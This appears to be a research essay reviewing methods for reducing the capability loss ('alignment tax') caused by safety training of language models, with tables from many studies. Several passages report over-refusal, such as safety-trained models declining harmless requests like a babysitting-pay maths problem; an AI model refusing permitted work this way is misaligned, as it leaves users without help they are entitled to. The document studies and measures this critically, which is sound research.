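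A greater difficulty is that the two kinds of training may cause a tax in different ways. Training on Alpaca pushes a model towards answering questions, which GSM8K and MMLU also reward. Refusal training does the opposite, and may reduce the model's ability by making it decline harmless questions. Giving refusals their own units does not ensure that those units respond only to harmful requests. A proper test would train the redundant units on refusals, then measure the attack success rate, the scores on ordinary tests and the share of harmless requests that the model declines because they sound alarming.

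NC State's announcement goes further than the evidence. It describes training techniques that "improve LLM safety while minimizing the 'alignment tax'" and make the AI safer "without significantly affecting performance". In Li and Kim's experiments, freezing preserved some existing safety, and training redundant units improved some measures of ability in a model whose safety they did not report. Neither experiment shows a model becoming safer with a smaller loss of ability. The abstract's more careful claim, that redundant units can minimize the tax "while achieving the alignment goal", is defensible if the goal is following instructions.

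### Safety training in selected attention heads

A study by researchers at Baidu and Peking University comes closer to the missing test, because it trains safety into a chosen part of a model and measures both safety and ability. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, worked with attention heads. They gave each head h a conflict score:

C(h) = ½ [1 − cos(g_safe, g_util)] · exp(H_gen − H_safe)

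g_safe is the gradient for the head's weights computed on harmful requests, and g_util is the same gradient computed on ordinary test questions. The first factor is 0 if both objectives would move the weights in the same direction and 1 if they would move them in opposite directions. H_gen ranks the heads from 0 to 1 by how much switching each one off changes the model's accuracy, and H_safe does the same for the model's refusals.

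For example, a head with opposed gradients, an accuracy rank of 0.9 and a refusal rank of 0.1 scores 1 × e^0.8, or about 2.2. A head with gradients at right angles, an accuracy rank of 0.2 and a refusal rank of 0.7 scores 0.5 × e^−0.5, or about 0.3, so safety training should do less damage in the second head.

Cai and colleagues trained three chat models on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones, including some written in the style of jailbreaks but harmless. They used LoRA and changed only the query matrices, which help to determine what each head attends to. In the table below, ability is the average accuracy on two knowledge tests and two mathematics tests. Safety is the share of harmful requests that the model resisted, averaged over three test sets. The trained models' figures are averages over three random seeds.

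| Heads trained | Llama 3.1: ability | Llama 3.1: safety | Qwen2.5: ability | Qwen2.5: safety | Mistral: ability | Mistral: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| Random 25% | 57.8 | 94.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| 25% with most conflict | 56.0 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| 25% with least conflict | 61.3 | 92.6 | 73.3 | 81.5 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

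The alignment tax was large in this experiment, unlike in Li and Kim's. Training all the heads lowered Llama's ability by 29.3 points. Training a random quarter of them lowered it by 8.3, and training the quarter with the least conflict lowered it by 4.8. Random selection therefore avoided about 72% of the loss, and choosing the right heads avoided another 12%. The figures were similar in Qwen, at 76% and 10%, while in Mistral they were 51% and 18%.

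Most of the benefit came from training fewer heads, so a random control is very important for Li and Kim's result. A bad choice of heads could still hurt performance. In Mistral, training only the quarter of heads with the most conflict lowered it by 16.2 points, more than training every head did.

The abstract's claim of a smaller loss of ability "without compromising safety" holds for Llama but not for Qwen or Mistral. Training only the low-conflict heads preserved more of those two models' ability but left them 7 or 8 points less safe than training all the heads.

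Training all the heads lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 87.4% to 20.8%. Some of this drop may have happened because the model stopped writing out its steps, so it may still have much of the underlying ability. One example in the paper asks for the total number of frogs in two lakes, where one has 45 and the other has 20% fewer. The model with all heads trained skipped the working and answered 66, while the model with only low-conflict heads trained worked through the steps and correctly answered 81. In another example, the model with all heads trained again skipped the working but got the right answer.

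These heads are not an alignment budget in Li and Kim's sense. A head can have a low conflict score because it matters a great deal to refusals, and such a head is not redundant. The study supports the broader idea that where safety training is applied affects the alignment tax, but it does not establish whether redundant units are a good place to apply it.

### Should safety go where safety already is?

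Several groups have done the reverse of what Li and Kim propose and trained the parts of a model that matter most to safety. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, ranked single weights by

|s_i · ∂S/∂θ_i|

where θ_i is a weight, S is the expected safety of the model's answers to harmful requests, as scored by a judge model, and s_i is a standard deviation that stands in for how far training is likely to move the weight. (This is a different group from the Qi and colleagues who studied fine-tuning in 2023.) They trained only the top 1% of weights on safe responses, for 100 steps, and compared this with training a random 1%. These are attack success rates on HarmBench:

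| Pretrained model | Before | Random 1% trained | LoRA | Most safety-critical 1% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 61.2% | 31.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1% | 46.2% | 23.4% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 32.7% | 18.4% | 5.2% |

(For Llama, the paper's text gives 35.0% for random weights and 9.1% for the chosen ones in what appears to be the same comparison. The gap is large either way.)

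*One Anchor for All* (2026) found a similar advantage in models that process images as well as text. In a Gemma model, training only the neurons chosen as safety neurons, which made up 0.03% of the parameters, brought the attack success rate to about 5%. Training the same number of random neurons brought it to between 14.5% and 17.7%, and training the whole model brought it to between 7% and 8%.

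These results suggest that training only redundant units may work poorly. Randomly chosen weights, most of which matter little to safety, learned refusals slowly, and redundant units might do even worse because they respond little to anything. However, Li and Kim's alignment budget is 20 times as large as the 1% in the table, and the extra capacity and longer training could make up for a poor choice of units. Training a random 5% of the weights still left the attack success rate above 20%, compared with about 6% for the safety-critical weights.

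Qi and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports the principle behind the alignment budget. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, training only the 10% of weights with the least effect on safety. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 78.0%, while the attack success rate rose only from 15.0% to 15.6%. Training a random 10% gave almost the same accuracy, 77.8%, but raised the attack success rate to 26.1%. Weights that matter little to one ability can evidently be trained for another while leaving the first almost intact. The alignment budget depends on the reverse, training the model to refuse while preserving everything else it can do. This is harder, because "everything else" covers far more than a set of harmful requests can test.

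Other methods depend on units being able to take over safety work from other units. *Addition by Subtraction* gradually removes safety-critical neurons and retrains the rest of the model to refuse. *NeuronGuard* (2026) suppresses the most important safety neurons during training, which is meant to spread safety across more neurons. It identifies those neurons again at intervals because the initial list soon goes out of date as the weights change. Li and Kim's list of redundant units could go out of date in the same way. Once a unit has learned part of a new task, it is no longer redundant, and further training may damage what it learned.

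### Learning a task by deleting weights

The alignment budget also rests on the assumption that a model can learn something substantial through a small change. The most extreme evidence for this comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, Deletion Tuning, sets fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

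The deletions come from the gate projection, a matrix in the feed-forward part of each block that controls how strongly each neuron's signal passes through. Each weight in this matrix gets a trainable number G, and during training the model uses

W · σ(αG)

in place of the weight W. The logistic function σ gives a value between 0 and 1, so each weight is partly switched on. As training proceeds, α rises from 1,000 to 10,000, which pushes nearly all of these values towards 0 or 1. At the end, the model keeps every weight with a positive G and deletes the rest. With α at 10,000, for instance, a G of 0.001 gives a value of 0.99995, and a G of −0.001 gives 0.00005.

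Lu and colleagues used this deletion method with reinforcement learning on maths problems, rewarding correct answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 60.27% to 83.55% on GSM8K, compared with 83.24% when they trained all its weights. A Qwen model with 30 billion weights rose from 49.41% to 58.54% across six maths tests, compared with 58.43% with full training. In smaller models, deletion fell somewhat short of full training. The smallest Llama model, with about a billion weights, rose from 1.21% to 54.44% on GSM8K with deletion and to 60.50% with full training.

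The method also caused little forgetting, a problem similar to the alignment tax. On six tests unrelated to the training, covering knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming, the Llama models stayed within one point of their original accuracy. Full training lowered their accuracy by 1.3 to 3.1 points.

This supports the assumption that new skills need not disturb the rest of a model, at least for mathematics. Lu and colleagues did not test safety, however, and did not specifically look for redundant weights. They used an importance score to choose initial deletions that seemed safe, but training determined the final selection. When they deleted weights by the score alone, without training, every model stayed within 2.4 points of its starting accuracy on the maths tests. This suggests that weights that do little are easy to find, but deleting them taught the models almost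 nothing by itself.

Their comparison with random selection complicates the result from attention heads. Training a random 0.05% of the weights to new values changed about as many weights as Deletion Tuning did but caused more forgetting. Across three methods (this one, a version that trained 1% of the weights, and LoRA), accuracy on the unrelated tests fell by as much as 5.4 points, more than the worst loss under full training. Lu and colleagues conclude that the small number of changed weights does not explain why their models forgot so little.

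The size of each change may be part of the explanation. Deleting a weight can move it only as far as zero. The random 0.05% were trained at a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the rate for full training on GSM8K, so a few weights could move much further. Li and Kim's method restricts which units training can change but doesn't limit the size of the changes.

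## Other ways to lower the alignment tax

Li and Kim tested their redundant-unit method on a model with almost no alignment tax to lower. The tax is far larger in some reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

### The tax in reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained all its weights on 1,000 harmful requests with refusals, going through the data five times. They did this with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same short passage of thought. In SafeChain, the model sees long chains of thought written by a larger model. The harm column gives the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that drew a harmful answer:

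| Model | AIME24 (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH500 | Average | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe on this test but lowered its reasoning accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers.

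Some of the 31-point loss may come from the model losing the habit of thinking at length rather than the ability to solve the problems. A model that sees the same short thought a thousand times could learn to think briefly about everything, including competition maths. Comparing how much the model writes before and after safety training would help show whether this happened. Cai and colleagues' model, which stopped writing out its steps, seems to have had a similar problem.

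The tax also varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by only two questions, or 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain data, so the text resembled what the model would have written itself. But its harm score fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on GPQA after training on SafeChain, and its harm score rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

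The tax also varies among ordinary chat models. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the safer of two answers. This lowered the GSM8K score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 75.4% to 62.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only a point, but the training did not make it safer on HarmBench, where its attack success rate rose from 13.8% to 18.3%.

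Llama-3-8B-RR, an existing safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is a better example of a low tax. In test results reported in *CLEAR* (2026), its HarmBench rate is 15.5%, compared with 32.3% for the original, and it scores 1.3 points higher on GSM8K and 0.6 points lower on MMLU. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models. This suggests that safety and reasoning can coexist in a finished model, but it doesn't measure a tax, since nobody knows how those models would have scored without safety training.

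### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep all its mathematical ability and still become less useful because it refuses too much. XSTest measures this over-refusal with harmless requests that sound dangerous, and it also includes harmful requests.

Ability tests are not enough to measure the alignment tax. *CLEAR* reports that Beaver-7B, a safety-trained relative of Alpaca-7B, scores only 1.6 points below Alpaca-7B on GSM8K and 4.3 points below it on MMLU, but refuses 23.6% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 1.2% for Alpaca-7B. A developer who looked only at GSM8K would think that safety training had done little harm. Over-refusal can also be present from the start. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refused 48.8% of the same requests before the researchers trained it.

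Ability tests sometimes count over-refusals as wrong answers. In one GSM8K problem, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting, and the task is to calculate her pay for 50 minutes. After Cai and colleagues safety-trained all of a model's attention heads, its response to this problem was an apology for being unable to answer.

Harm tests can reward over-refusal. Huang and colleagues give a request for the f-word in Spanish as an example of a harmful question, and write that answering it clearly violates the safety rule. Many users would disagree. A model that refused to answer would be rated safer by their measure but would frustrate a student of Spanish.

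### Training on the model's own answers

Several groups followed up on Huang and colleagues' idea that unfamiliar text causes part of the tax. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model writes its own safety data. An instruction steers it towards refusing harmful requests, and it then trains on the resulting reasoning and refusals.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that this isn't enough, because the training text is still fixed in advance. In their method, the model being trained (the student) answers each request afresh. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) reads the same answer, but also gets a hidden instruction c, which encourages refusal for a harmful request and helpfulness for a harmless one. For a request q and an answer y, training minimises

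Σ_t KL( teacher(· | c, q, y_<t) ‖ student(· | q, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the answer before position t, and KL measures how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differ. Suppose the student gives "Here" a probability of 60% as the first word of a reply to a bomb request, and the teacher gives it 5%. The difference is large, so training corrects it strongly. Where the two models agree, training changes almost nothing.

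This works only if the teacher is safer than the student, and a vague instruction may not make it safer. Fu and colleagues therefore tried 30 instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer from the original model into a safe one. For the three instructions they compared in training, this rate ranged from 9% to 78%, and a higher rate meant a safer student in all three models tested.

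They report a better balance of safety and reasoning than with SafeChain or ThinkSafe data in five models. The smallest models gained the most, with 8.85 points for one with 1.5 billion weights and 5.49 for one with 0.6 billion. *ThinkSafe*, however, reports that its method did nearly as well as on-policy self-distillation on the same 0.6-billion-weight model and took much less time.

Other methods change the training. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then uses reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes earlier work that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. This reverses Li and Kim's freezing method by protecting the model's abilities from safety training.

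### Mixing in data and averaging weights

The older remedies don't look for the cause of the tax. One is to mix in pretraining text, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

Another approach is to average the weights from before and after alignment:

θ = (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after

Another remedy is to average a model's weights from before and after RLHF. With α = 0.5, a weight that went from 0.2 to 0.6 ends up at 0.4. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF damaged translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Averaging worked best among the remedies they tried, though a slight loss remained.

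The obvious worry is that going halfway back to the old model also brings back half of its faults. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tested this on two chat models. They trained the models on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation and then with DPO, and compared several remedies. "Ordinary data" here means 10,000 general instructions and not pretraining text. StrongREJECT measures resistance to harmful requests, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, such as a required format. Higher is better throughout:

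| Treatment | Llama 3.1: StrongREJECT | Llama 3.1: IFEval | Llama 3.1: MMLU | Qwen2.5: StrongREJECT | Qwen2.5: IFEval | Qwen2.5: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| With averaged weights | 83.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 72.9 |
| With ordinary data | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
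| With LoRA | 99.9 | 16.8 | 61.2 | 100.0 | 29.4 | 64.8 |
| With gradient projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 |

Averaging recovered most of the lost ability to follow instructions but removed a good part of the safety. In Llama, mixing in ordinary data did worse than averaging on both measures. It also took 4 hours 5 minutes in a related test, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain training. LoRA did surprisingly badly, and I return to it below only because other researchers recommend it for this purpose.

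### Projecting safety updates away from other abilities

Gradient projection, the last row of the table, is Sun and colleagues' own method. They compute the gradient of the loss on a few ordinary tasks, which shows the directions in which a change of weights would affect those tasks. They turn these into perpendicular directions u_j of length 1, and remove those directions from the safety gradient g:

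g′ = g − Σ_j (g · u_j) u_j

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g = (2, 1) and a single ordinary direction u = (0.6, 0.8). Then g · u = 2, and subtracting 2u from g leaves g′ = (0.8, −0.6). A small step along g′ still makes the model safer but hardly changes its loss on the ordinary task, because g′ and u are at right angles.

This guarantee holds only for small steps and only for the tasks used to compute the directions. The directions go out of date as the weights change, so the researchers recompute them every 5 steps in DPO. When they computed the directions only once, the model scored no better on the factual test SimpleQA than it did without projection. Protecting a single ability also did little for others. The model scored 1.9% on SimpleQA with a direction computed from helpfulness data, compared with 3.2% with one computed from truthfulness data.

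In Llama, projection produced a safer model than averaging did, but one that followed instructions somewhat less well. Projection worked better in Qwen, where it kept nearly all of the IFEval score at full safety, although MMLU fell by 2.9 points, twice as much as without projection.

The paper's headline figure makes the method look better than this. It is an "average gain" over ten tests, which rises from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama when projection is added. Because the figure averages percentage changes, a test with very low scores can dominate it. Projection raised Llama's SimpleQA score from 0.28% to 3.28%, which alone adds 15.8 points to the average, more than the total improvement of 13.2 points. Averaged over the other nine tests, projection did slightly worse than plain safety training. For Qwen, SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 points of the 8.8-point improvement. Sun and colleagues do advise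 readers to look at the individual tests.

Niu and colleagues protect the outputs of each layer instead of the loss. They run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code through the model and collect the inputs to each weight matrix W as the columns of a matrix K. If a change Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

and the layer treats those inputs exactly as before. The set of such changes is called the null space. For example, suppose that ordinary inputs look like (2, 1, 0) or (1, 3, 0), with a zero in third place. Training can then change any weight that multiplies the third number without affecting them. A harmful request that arrives as (1, 1, 2) will get a different output.

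Unlike the guarantee for gradient projection, this one holds for steps of any size. But real inputs leave hardly any direction completely unused, so the researchers also allow changes along directions that the sample barely uses. A larger sample leaves fewer such directions. When they increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, ability improved and safety got worse.

They combined this with reinforcement learning, using a safety classifier to score the answers. The HarmBench attack success rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 13.8% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while GSM8K scores rose by 1.0 and 0.3 points. The GSM8K result is a little less convincing because the protected sample included problems from the same dataset, but scores on MATH, a separate test, changed by less than half a point. The largest loss was on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions,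 where Llama's score fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

The usual way to stop reinforcement learning from damaging a model is to penalise the model for drifting from its original version. Niu and colleagues compared this with projection and found that the penalty preserved ability but lost much of the safety, which makes sense because the original model is less safe. With neither method, the model became safe but lost ability. Projection was also faster, taking 85 seconds per training step for Llama, compared with 108 for the penalty.

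### Light adapters for reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, claim that a much simpler remedy works for reasoning models. They used the DirectRefusal data that had badly damaged the models in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but trained only a LoRA adapter. Three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, became about as safe as with full training and kept nearly all of their ability in maths, science and programming. Ability fell slightly in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-weight model on programming.

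A rank of 1 was enough, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needed only 8,192 trainable numbers. Full training changed each matrix in many more directions, with an effective rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. The researchers think most of those changes were unnecessary for refusals and interfered with reasoning. They got the best results from the middle layers and from a single matrix in each feed-forward part.

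They explain this with a simplified model in which both the old ability and safety are linear maps. Full training on safety then wipes out the old ability. With LoRA, the loss on the old task is at most about

C · (r − r_s) / d

where C is a constant, r is the adapter's rank, r_s is the rank that safety needs, and d measures how many directions the old ability is spread over. If r is 3 higher than necessary, the loss is up to 19% of C for d = 15.5, but only 2.5% for d = 118.5. An ability that uses many directions can afford to lose a few.

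The model assumes that the signals for safety and for the old ability are orthogonal. This is a strong assumption, because a major purpose of the experiments is to test whether safety can be separated from other abilities.

The theory predicts that LoRA will protect simpler abilities less well. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and LoRA did not achieve a good balance between safety and following instructions. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' results. However, the model was much smaller than the other three, so its size could be the reason.

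Mathematics is harder to fit into this account. In *CLEAR*, a rank-8 LoRA adapter lowered the GSM8K score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 75.1% to 66.7%, almost as much as full training did. Solving maths problems ought to be a complex ability in a chat model too. The rank may have been too high, or the adapter may have been in the wrong place, the attention part instead of the feed-forward part. Training the same model with a rank-1 adapter in the feed-forward part would help test these explanations.

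### Choosing attention heads by conflict

Cai and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, trains only the quarter of attention heads in which safety training conflicts least with ordinary tasks. They also combined it with PCGrad, an older form of gradient projection that removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes the ordinary one. The scores are averages over the same ability and safety tests as before:

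| Heads trained | Llama 3.1: ability | Llama 3.1: safety | Qwen2.5: ability | Qwen2.5: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| All, no projection | 36.8 | 90.6 | 49.9 | 88.7 |
| All, with projection | 59.7 | 89.8 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| Random 25%, with projection | 60.2 | 89.8 | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| 25% with least conflict, with projection | 64.8 | 89.7 | 74.2 | 80.4 |

In Llama, projection alone recovered 23 of the 29 lost points, and choosing the heads as well recovered another 5. In Qwen, choosing the heads as well as using projection made no difference to ability but made the model 3 points safer.

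The conflict scores seem less stable than the main results suggest. Cai and colleagues sorted the heads into four groups of equal size and trained each group separately. A group's average conflict score predicted how much ability was lost per point of safety gained, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.95, but each correlation rests on only four data points.

A test with less data is more worrying. When the researchers computed Qwen's scores from the original 500 MMLU questions, the model solved 36% of the GSM8K problems after they trained the group with the most conflict and 84% after they trained the group with the least. With scores from 100 questions, the figures were 87% and 80%. The low-conflict group still had the better average over all four ability tests, but its lead shrank from 18.5 points to 0.8. The researchers describe the diagnosis as robust to the smaller sample, which is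 true of Llama but hardly of Qwen.

Computing the scores from GSM8K problems instead of MMLU questions changed which group was best to train. In Llama, the GSM8K score was then 63.4% after training the low-conflict group and 83.4% after training the group with the next-lowest conflict. The researchers' explanation is that switching off one head rarely breaks a chain of reasoning, because other heads can compensate, so the test underestimates how much reasoning depends on that head.

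Another possibility is that the GSM8K results depend on whether the model keeps writing out its steps. A model that stops doing so can lose 50 points at once, and chance may play a large part in which training runs cause this. Picking heads based on such results would be risky without repeating the runs. The diagnosis is also slow, taking about a minute per head, or some 17 hours for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1, though it is needed only once per model.

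### An adapter that switches on by degrees

The remedies so far give every request the same retrained model. The method in *CLEAR* leaves the original model frozen and adds a LoRA adapter for safety, with a gate that controls how strongly the adapter acts on each request x:

h′ = (W + g(x)ΔW)h

Here h is the input to a layer, ΔW is the adapter's change to the weights, and g(x) is a number between 0 (the original model) and 1 (the adapter at full strength).

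The gate is a small network that reads the model's hidden states from three layers. The researchers trained it on about 262,000 requests labelled harmful or harmless, including jailbreaks and harmless requests written to look like them. Besides training it to classify requests, they penalised it when a harmful request did not outscore a harmless one by a target gap. If the target gap is 0.7, the harmful request scores 0.8 and the harmless one scores 0.3, the penalty is 0.2. They trained the adapter only on harmful requests with safe answers.

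When a user sends a request, the model first reads it with the adapter off to compute g. It then reads the request again with the adapter at strength g and writes the answer, keeping g fixed throughout.

| Model and training | HarmBench attack success | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| All weights trained | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
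| LoRA, always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |
| **Gemma-2-2B-it** | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% | 56.7% |
| All weights trained | 0.0% | 5.2% | 38.1% | 55.5% |
| LoRA, always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% | 54.5% |
| CLEAR | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 55.4% |

This worked well for Llama, which became almost completely safe on HarmBench, scored 7.1 points higher on GSM8K than when all its weights were trained, and refused fewer harmless requests than with either alternative. However, it lost 3.1 points on MMLU, slightly more than with the alternatives. The results for Gemma were less encouraging. It lost nearly 5 points on GSM8K, and its over-refusal doubled, while the simpler methods barely changed it.

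If the gate stayed closed for harmless requests, there should be no loss on MMLU or GSM8K. Figures for four Qwen2.5 models suggest that it doesn't close very far. In the three smaller ones, the average gate score was only 0.07 to 0.09 higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and in the 7-billion-weight model it was 0.24 higher. HarmBench attack success still fell to between 0.25% and 2%. The adapter must have been acting at a fairly similar strength on both kinds of request, so some of the benefit may come from using a weaker adapter rather than from switching it on and off. A version with g fixed at its average value would show how much the gate contributes. The gate appears to separate the two kinds of request more clearly in Llama.

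The gate also creates a new way to fail. If a jailbreak gets a low score, the original model answers it with the safety adapter mostly off. The researchers acknowledge this and note that they tested only single requests to relatively small models.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Needed in advance | Added when the model runs | Safety and ability tested on the same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
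| Ordinary data mixed in | Thousands of ordinary examples | Nothing | Yes |
| Averaged weights | The weights from before safety training | Nothing | Yes |
| Self-distillation | Requests labelled harmful or harmless, and a good hidden instruction | Nothing | Yes |
| Gradient projection | 100 to 200 examples for each protected ability | Nothing | Yes |
| Null-space projection | About 1,000 ordinary examples | Nothing | Yes |
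| Rank-1 LoRA | Only the safety data | Nothing, once merged into the weights | Yes |
| Low-conflict heads | Harmful and ordinary examples, and a test of every head | Nothing | Yes |
| CLEAR | Requests labelled harmful or harmless | A gate and a second reading of each request | Yes |
| Redundant units | A score for every unit | Nothing | No |

Projection looks like the most promising of these for chat models, since two groups got good results with different versions of it, and it also helped in Cai and colleagues' experiments. Its main weakness is that developers have to list the abilities they want to protect, and may only learn from users that they forgot one. For reasoning models, rank-1 LoRA takes so little compute that it seems sensible to try it first, as long as someone also checks for over-refusal and jailbreaks, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test.

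The safety figures aren't comparable enough across papers to rank the remedies more finely. Before any remedy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a HarmBench attack success rate of 7.5% in Niu and colleagues' tests and 32.3% in *CLEAR*, although its GSM8K scores in the two papers are within half a point of each other. The two groups used different judges, and the gap in attack success rate is larger than most of the differences between remedies.

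## Whether safety sits in a few components

Both of Li and Kim's techniques require a developer to identify which units serve safety. Wei and colleagues' results with ranks cast some doubt on the project page's view of the neuron as the "atomic functional unit" of safety. Other researchers locate refusals in attention heads or in directions that span thousands of neurons, and one group argues that safety has no separate location in a model.

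### Neurons that transfer safety between models

Li and Kim's removals left open whether a small group of units is enough to produce refusals. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this for neurons in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, an early version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. (A different Chen led the study that retrained only the output layer of a base model.)

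They gave three base models instruction training and then used DPO to make them prefer harmless answers. For each feed-forward neuron they compared the activation before safety training, a, with the activation after it, a′, on the same text:

change score = √(average of (a − a′)²)

The average covers all the tokens in the model's answers. For example, if a neuron's activation stays at 0.5 on one token and rises from 1 to 3 on another, the squared differences are 0 and 4, their average is 2, and the score is the square root of 2, about 1.4.

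To test the neurons with the highest scores, Chen and colleagues ran the two versions of a model side by side. At each step they copied those neurons' activations from the safety-trained version into the other, let that version choose the next token, and then had both versions read the longer text. A scoring model rated the finished answers, with lower scores for safer ones. These are the results of copying 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the feed-forward neurons depending on the model:

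| Model | Harmful prompts | Before safety training | With copied activations | After safety training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Llama 2 | HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral | BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Mistral | HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma | BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
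| Gemma | HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

The headline claim is that about 5% of the neurons restore 90% of the safety. Measured as a share of the gap, this holds on BeaverTails for Llama 2 and Mistral but not for Gemma, and on HarmBench for none of the three. Copying the activations into a base model without instruction training closed only about two thirds of the gap on BeaverTails.

Even so, copying the safety neurons had a large effect, while copying the same number of random neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, had none. Five training runs with different random seeds produced nearly the same list of safety neurons, and the models' perplexity hardly changed.

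However, a copied activation also depends on computation in earlier blocks. Suppose an early block of the safety-trained model detects a bomb request, and a neuron in a late block responds by making "Sorry" more likely. Copying the late neuron's activation into the other model makes "Sorry" more likely there too, even though that model's own early blocks detected nothing. The experiment therefore shows that the decision to refuse passes through these neurons, but the rest of the safety-trained model may still be needed to make that decision. Copying the weights, the test suggested earlier for Li and Kim's units, would avoid this problem.

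### Shared neurons and the alignment tax

Chen and colleagues used the same method to find neurons that change when a model learns to be helpful. About 15,000 of these were also safety neurons. They copied the activations of these shared neurons from a model trained for helpfulness into a model trained for safety. In Llama 2, this raised the helpfulness score by 9.3 points but worsened the safety score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction made the helpful model safer and less helpful, and the pattern was the same in Mistral and Gemma. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons.

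This fits Li and Kim's idea that many units have two roles, but it explains only one kind of alignment tax. Chen and colleagues use the term to mean a loss of helpfulness in conversation. The neurons they found for reasoning overlapped much less with the safety neurons, so competition for shared neurons doesn't obviously explain why safety training can lower a model's scores on maths tests by 20 or 30 points.

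The conflict also looks milder when the shared neurons are switched to their safe activations, which lowered helpfulness by 3.5 points in Llama 2 and 1.1 in Mistral. The opposite switch had raised it by 9.3 and 7.3 points. At least in those two models, the shared neurons can apparently support safety while keeping most of their contribution to helpfulness.

### Attention heads

Chen and colleagues' training method multiplies each neuron's activation by a trained factor, and they applied it only to the feed-forward parts. Their models could hardly have learned to refuse anywhere else, so finding safety in those parts isn't evidence that attention matters less. Zhao and colleagues switched neurons off in ordinary chat models and found most of Llama 2's safety neurons in the attention parts.

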